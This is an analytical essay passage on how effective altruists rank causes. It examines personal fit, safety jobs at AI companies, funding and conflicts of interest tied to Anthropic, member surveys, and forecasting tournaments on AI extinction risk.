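80,000 Hours accepts that if everyone followed its advice, its list would have to be totally different. It aims to steer most of its readers, but not all, towards its top problems. When people coordinate, their fit relative to one another matters too. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in research and 8 in policy, while Ben would do 9 in research and 3 in policy. Both would do the most good in research, but there is only one research job. If Ana takes it and Ben goes into policy, they do 13 units in total. If they swap, they do 17, even though Ana is the better researcher.

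Careers also last longer than rankings. Someone who trained in priorities research because it was a top recommendation in 2016 would have seen it leave the list in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit* suggests choosing a type of role first, which partly addresses this problem. A good salesperson can move fairly easily to an organisation working on another cause, but would find it much harder to become equally good at something else. This approach works less well for specialists such as the chemist, whose skill is valuable because it is narrow.

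A safety job at an AI company is the hardest to rank. It gives researchers access to the strongest models and a chance to change how the company trains them, but it may also help the company release dangerous systems sooner or make the company look more responsible than it is. 80,000 Hours says people can do a lot of accidental harm at AI companies, and thinks such jobs are good only for people who stay firmly focused on having a positive impact. Coefficient Giving believes many employees of the leading companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

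The formula for personal fit is dangerous here because it multiplies harm as well as good. If a typical employee in the role does 2 units of harm, someone three times as productive does 6. The company will probably fill the job anyway, so a candidate should still ask what they would do differently from the runner-up, such as refusing to approve a release or resigning over one.

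## Whether community dynamics steered priorities toward AI

80,000 Hours ranks AI first, gets most of its money from the largest funder of AI safety, and advises people who may go on to work for that funder's grantees. Critics of effective altruism see a pattern in arrangements like this and argue that the movement turned to AI less because of its methods than because of who joined, who paid and whom the members trusted.

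Community dynamics could easily influence these methods, because AI's lead over other causes depends on how much future generations count and how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has measured either. If the people who choose those numbers joined the community because they already feared AI, and now have jobs and friendships that depend on the cause, their scores may simply reflect those fears, even if everyone acts in good faith.

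The charge combines several possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Suspected cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The founders already cared about AI | AI among the first priorities, before anyone compared causes |
| A few donors paid for AI work | Opinions and projects that follow the donors' money, up or down |
| Members deferred to respected figures | Widely shared estimates that trace back to a few people |
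| People who disagreed stayed out or left | Most concern among the most involved, though few individuals changed their minds |
| Members had a stake in AI companies | Leniency towards the companies, and a preference for safety work that helps their products |

### The critics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made an academic version of the charge in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that research on existential risk had developed around beliefs that few people hold, such as total utilitarianism and longtermism, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not define dangers that face everyone. They wanted scholars to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of how bad that would be. Cremer wrote afterwards that colleagues had worried about losing funders if the paper came out.

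If fear of funders silences people, the evidence would be papers that nobody wrote, which are hard to count. At least some criticism was published, including Thorstad's critiques of the mathematics of existential risk, which came out through the Global Priorities Institute, an organization that Open Philanthropy's money helped to start.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended the movement, is much harsher. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. Much of the essay concerns the conduct of leading figures, including their friendship with Sam Bankman-Fried before his fraud came to light. That conduct is a reason to defer to them less, but it is little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

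In *Effective Altruism Is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026), Williams argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published the same month, that AI safety funding mostly distributes money within a self-selecting community of researchers and activists. By Davis's count, Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks and about $150 million for global health and development.

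The $490 million covers more than AI, since Coefficient Giving puts its AI safety commitments for that year at $351 million. Davis also argues that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic's market value doesn't measure spending on AI safety, because investors are paying for a company that sells AI.

The US administration has its own reasons for attacking the movement, which it associates with calls for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the presidential adviser David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said a few billionaires had funded. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Department of War was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism".

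### Where the usual causes came from

Rethink Priorities accepts part of the charge, describing the movement's focus on a few established cause areas as "partly historically contingent". Effective altruists began with global health, then added catastrophic risks and animal welfare. These additions depended largely on the available research and on early members' cities and academic communities, and much less on systematic comparison. Funders and research teams then organised themselves around those areas. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 only 2% of the movement's prioritization effort went into comparing projects across causes.

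Rethink Priorities raises money for that kind of comparison, so it has an interest in calling such work neglected. The history is still plausible. Some of the movement's founders were philosophers in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute had been studying human extinction since 2005. If the movement had started around a medical school, it might have put pandemics first.

The founders' prior beliefs explain less about why the organisations that now matter most prioritise AI. GiveWell's first list of priority causes omitted AI, and 80,000 Hours began with global health. Berger and Tuna doubted the case for AI before they accepted it. If early commitments had persisted, global health would have benefited the most.

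### What members believe

In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause among respondents to the movement's regular survey, but by 2024 AI had caught up. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated each of these causes a top or near-top priority. AI was a top priority for 35% and global health for 30%. Only AI and animal welfare gained support between 2022 and 2024.

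More involved members of the movement care more about AI. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, including catastrophic risks, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7%. For helping people in the near term, the shares were 29.6% and 45.8%, respectively. Engagement predicted these answers better than age, gender or year of joining.

Selection alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new members favour AI and nobody changes their mind. If 60% of those 300 become highly engaged, but only 30% of the others do, the highly engaged group will contain 180 people who favour AI and 210 who don't. Support for AI would then be 46% among the highly engaged and 20% among everyone else.

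In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of 1,944 respondents said their priority had changed since they joined the movement, and most of those had moved away from global poverty. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, 55% of those who chose the long-term future had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. If the movement had only attracted people who already feared AI, fewer members would have changed cause.

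In the survey, members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has been a central topic from the start, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future as their priority, after adjusting for other differences. People who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so. The survey can't show whether these groups heard better arguments, came under social pressure, or already leaned that way. The statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

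These surveys also compare different volunteers each year instead of following the same people. Anyone who left because of the turn to AI has dropped out of the data, which makes AI look more popular than it would among everyone who ever joined. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by an insider, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. Some of them have presumably stopped answering too, which biases the results in the other direction.

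Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with longtermism fell slightly while support for work on AI rose, which counts against the idea that philosophy drove the recent change. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people who watched AI improve could have become more worried about it without caring any more about the far future.

### Money and trust

If members' opinions followed funding, they should have shifted when funding changed. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which had supported work on long-term risks, collapsed in late 2022. Support for most causes fell over the next two years, which Pedersen and Moss think the loss of funds may have contributed to, but support for AI kept rising. This is a weak test, because Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety and ChatGPT was released in the same month as the collapse.

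Donors have more obvious power over which projects exist. Survey respondents in 2024 would have given long-term causes about 35% of the movement's resources, but by Davis's count these causes received 58% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. Work on digital minds had to wait until Good Ventures changed its position, regardless of what the funder's staff thought of the work. A cause can therefore grow large because one couple believes in it, even if the movement's wider membership is unenthusiastic.

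How the couple came to believe in it therefore matters. Tuna credits AI progress and trust in the colleagues closest to it. Those colleagues did examine their own assumptions. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team that Open Philanthropy was setting up in early 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes, which one summary put as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team could still find mistakes, but by then Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for about four years and had spent a lot of money on it.

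Surveys provide less evidence about deference among ordinary members. In 2024, respondents who rated AI highly as a priority were less likely to think the movement should defer to mainstream experts, but nobody asked how far they deferred to each other.

### Does the origin of a belief matter?

Defenders reply that where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone may fear AI because their friends do, and AI may still be dangerous. This is correct, but it doesn't help a donor who has treated the movement's agreement as evidence.

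Suppose a donor starts out 20% confident that the danger is large. If a community like this one would focus on AI 90% of the time when the danger is large and 30% of the time when it is small, learning of that focus should raise the donor's confidence to 43%. If social pressure would produce the same focus 80% of the time even when the danger is small, confidence should rise only to 22%. The critics' argument can remove the support the consensus seemed to provide, but lowering the donor's confidence below 20% would take evidence that AI is safe.

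What helps here is the judgment of people whom the movement did not select.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups moved only slightly closer together over months of structured debate.

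An eightfold difference is large enough to change a ranking. Using the latest budgets and assuming about a 3% chance of catastrophe, AI risk scored 0.6 points higher than lead exposure on 80,000 Hours' scale. With the superforecasters' figure, it would score about 1.2 points lower than lead exposure.

The failure to converge also casts some doubt on the view that people join the movement because its arguments are good. The superforecasters heard arguments for worrying about AI, had a reason to get the answer right, and mostly kept their opinions. A few months may have been too short to persuade them, or people may come to believe in AI risk partly by spending years among others who do.

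Neither group was neutral, though. People often become experts on a danger because it worries them. Superforecasters earned their reputations on short-term questions, where predicting no dramatic change is usually right, and that habit could mislead them about a new technology. The same difficulty affects *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

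A smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all of them experts, predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

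Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that then happened, while experts had given 24.6%. Berger has since acknowledged that people who expected powerful AI soon had been more accurate than those who expected it later.

In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20years, which now looks cautious. This is some evidence against the critics, because if community dynamics had led the movement to exaggerate AI, it should have predicted too much progress.

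Still, predicting that AI will advance quickly is different from predicting that it will kill everyone. A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 might have averaged their estimates and put the chance of extinction at 1.7%. Trusting only the experts would raise that to 3%. The results on AI progress justify moving somewhat toward the experts' estimate, but they can't justify the 20% that the concerned group in the smaller study gave.

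### Concern outside the movement

Worry about AI no longer depends on effective altruists. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and heads of leading AI companies called for development to slow down. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Abi Olvera, a member of the effective altruism movement, writes in *Effective altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety now has its own training programmes, and that many people join because they care about AI and its risks, not because of effective altruism.

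This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the fear as one subculture's obsession, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because movement donors have spent years paying for research and publicity about the danger. Members of the public who fear AI also haven't compared AI safety with malaria nets or judged what another million dollars would achieve. Agreement that the danger is real therefore supports the importance score but doesn't make the rest of the ranking more certain.

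Defenders also point out that the movement never abandoned its other causes. Olvera lists malaria nets, lead removal and housing reform among its achievements, and cites GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives. Davis's figures for 2025 don't include the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving set aside for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, about as much as it expected to commit to AI safety. A funder that spends this much on poor children is hard to describe as mainly funding its friends. But this doesn't show that the AI share is the right size, or that the AI money goes to the best AI projects.

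### Ties to AI companies

Effective altruists made AI a priority before Anthropic was founded in 2021. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and 80,000 Hours ranked it first in 2016. Anthropic's money therefore can't explain the original choice, but it could help explain why effective altruists stick with it, now that AI fortunes may bring charities tens of billions of dollars a year.

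The personal ties are older and unusually close. When Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister. Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI and also advised Open Philanthropy. He and his sister later founded Anthropic with five others. Moskovitz was one of its first investors, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Carlsmith moved there from Open Philanthropy the same year to help design its AI's character, and explained his decision in an essay that communications staff at both organisations saw before publication.

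None of this shows that anyone made a grant for the wrong reason, and people who take AI seriously were always likely to know one another. But the conflict of interest exists even if every belief about the danger is true, and it mainly affects which AI work gets support. Someone with Anthropic shares could lose a lot of money if governments halted AI development, and could gain if safety research made the company's models easier to sell. Davis notes that several kinds of safety research, including training models on human feedback, have also made AI more capable. A shareholder may sincerely overrate such research and underrate a halt to development.

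Anthropic has drawn plenty of open criticism from people who share its worries. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks runs, led a public statement about the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2026) argued that a company building a technology it thinks could kill everyone has a duty to do all it can to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to do so.

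Those critics show that people in the wider field can still speak freely. They are weaker evidence about people who hold shares in the company, work for it or hope for its founders' donations, because those people have something to lose. Disclosure helps outsiders spot these conflicts of interest but doesn't remove the bias. METR goes further by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, though it could use the funds. When a donor has to rely on advisers with a stake, the advice that would cost the advisers money deserves the most trust. For example, an Anthropic shareholder who argues for a pause is more convincing than one who argues for another grant to study the company's models.
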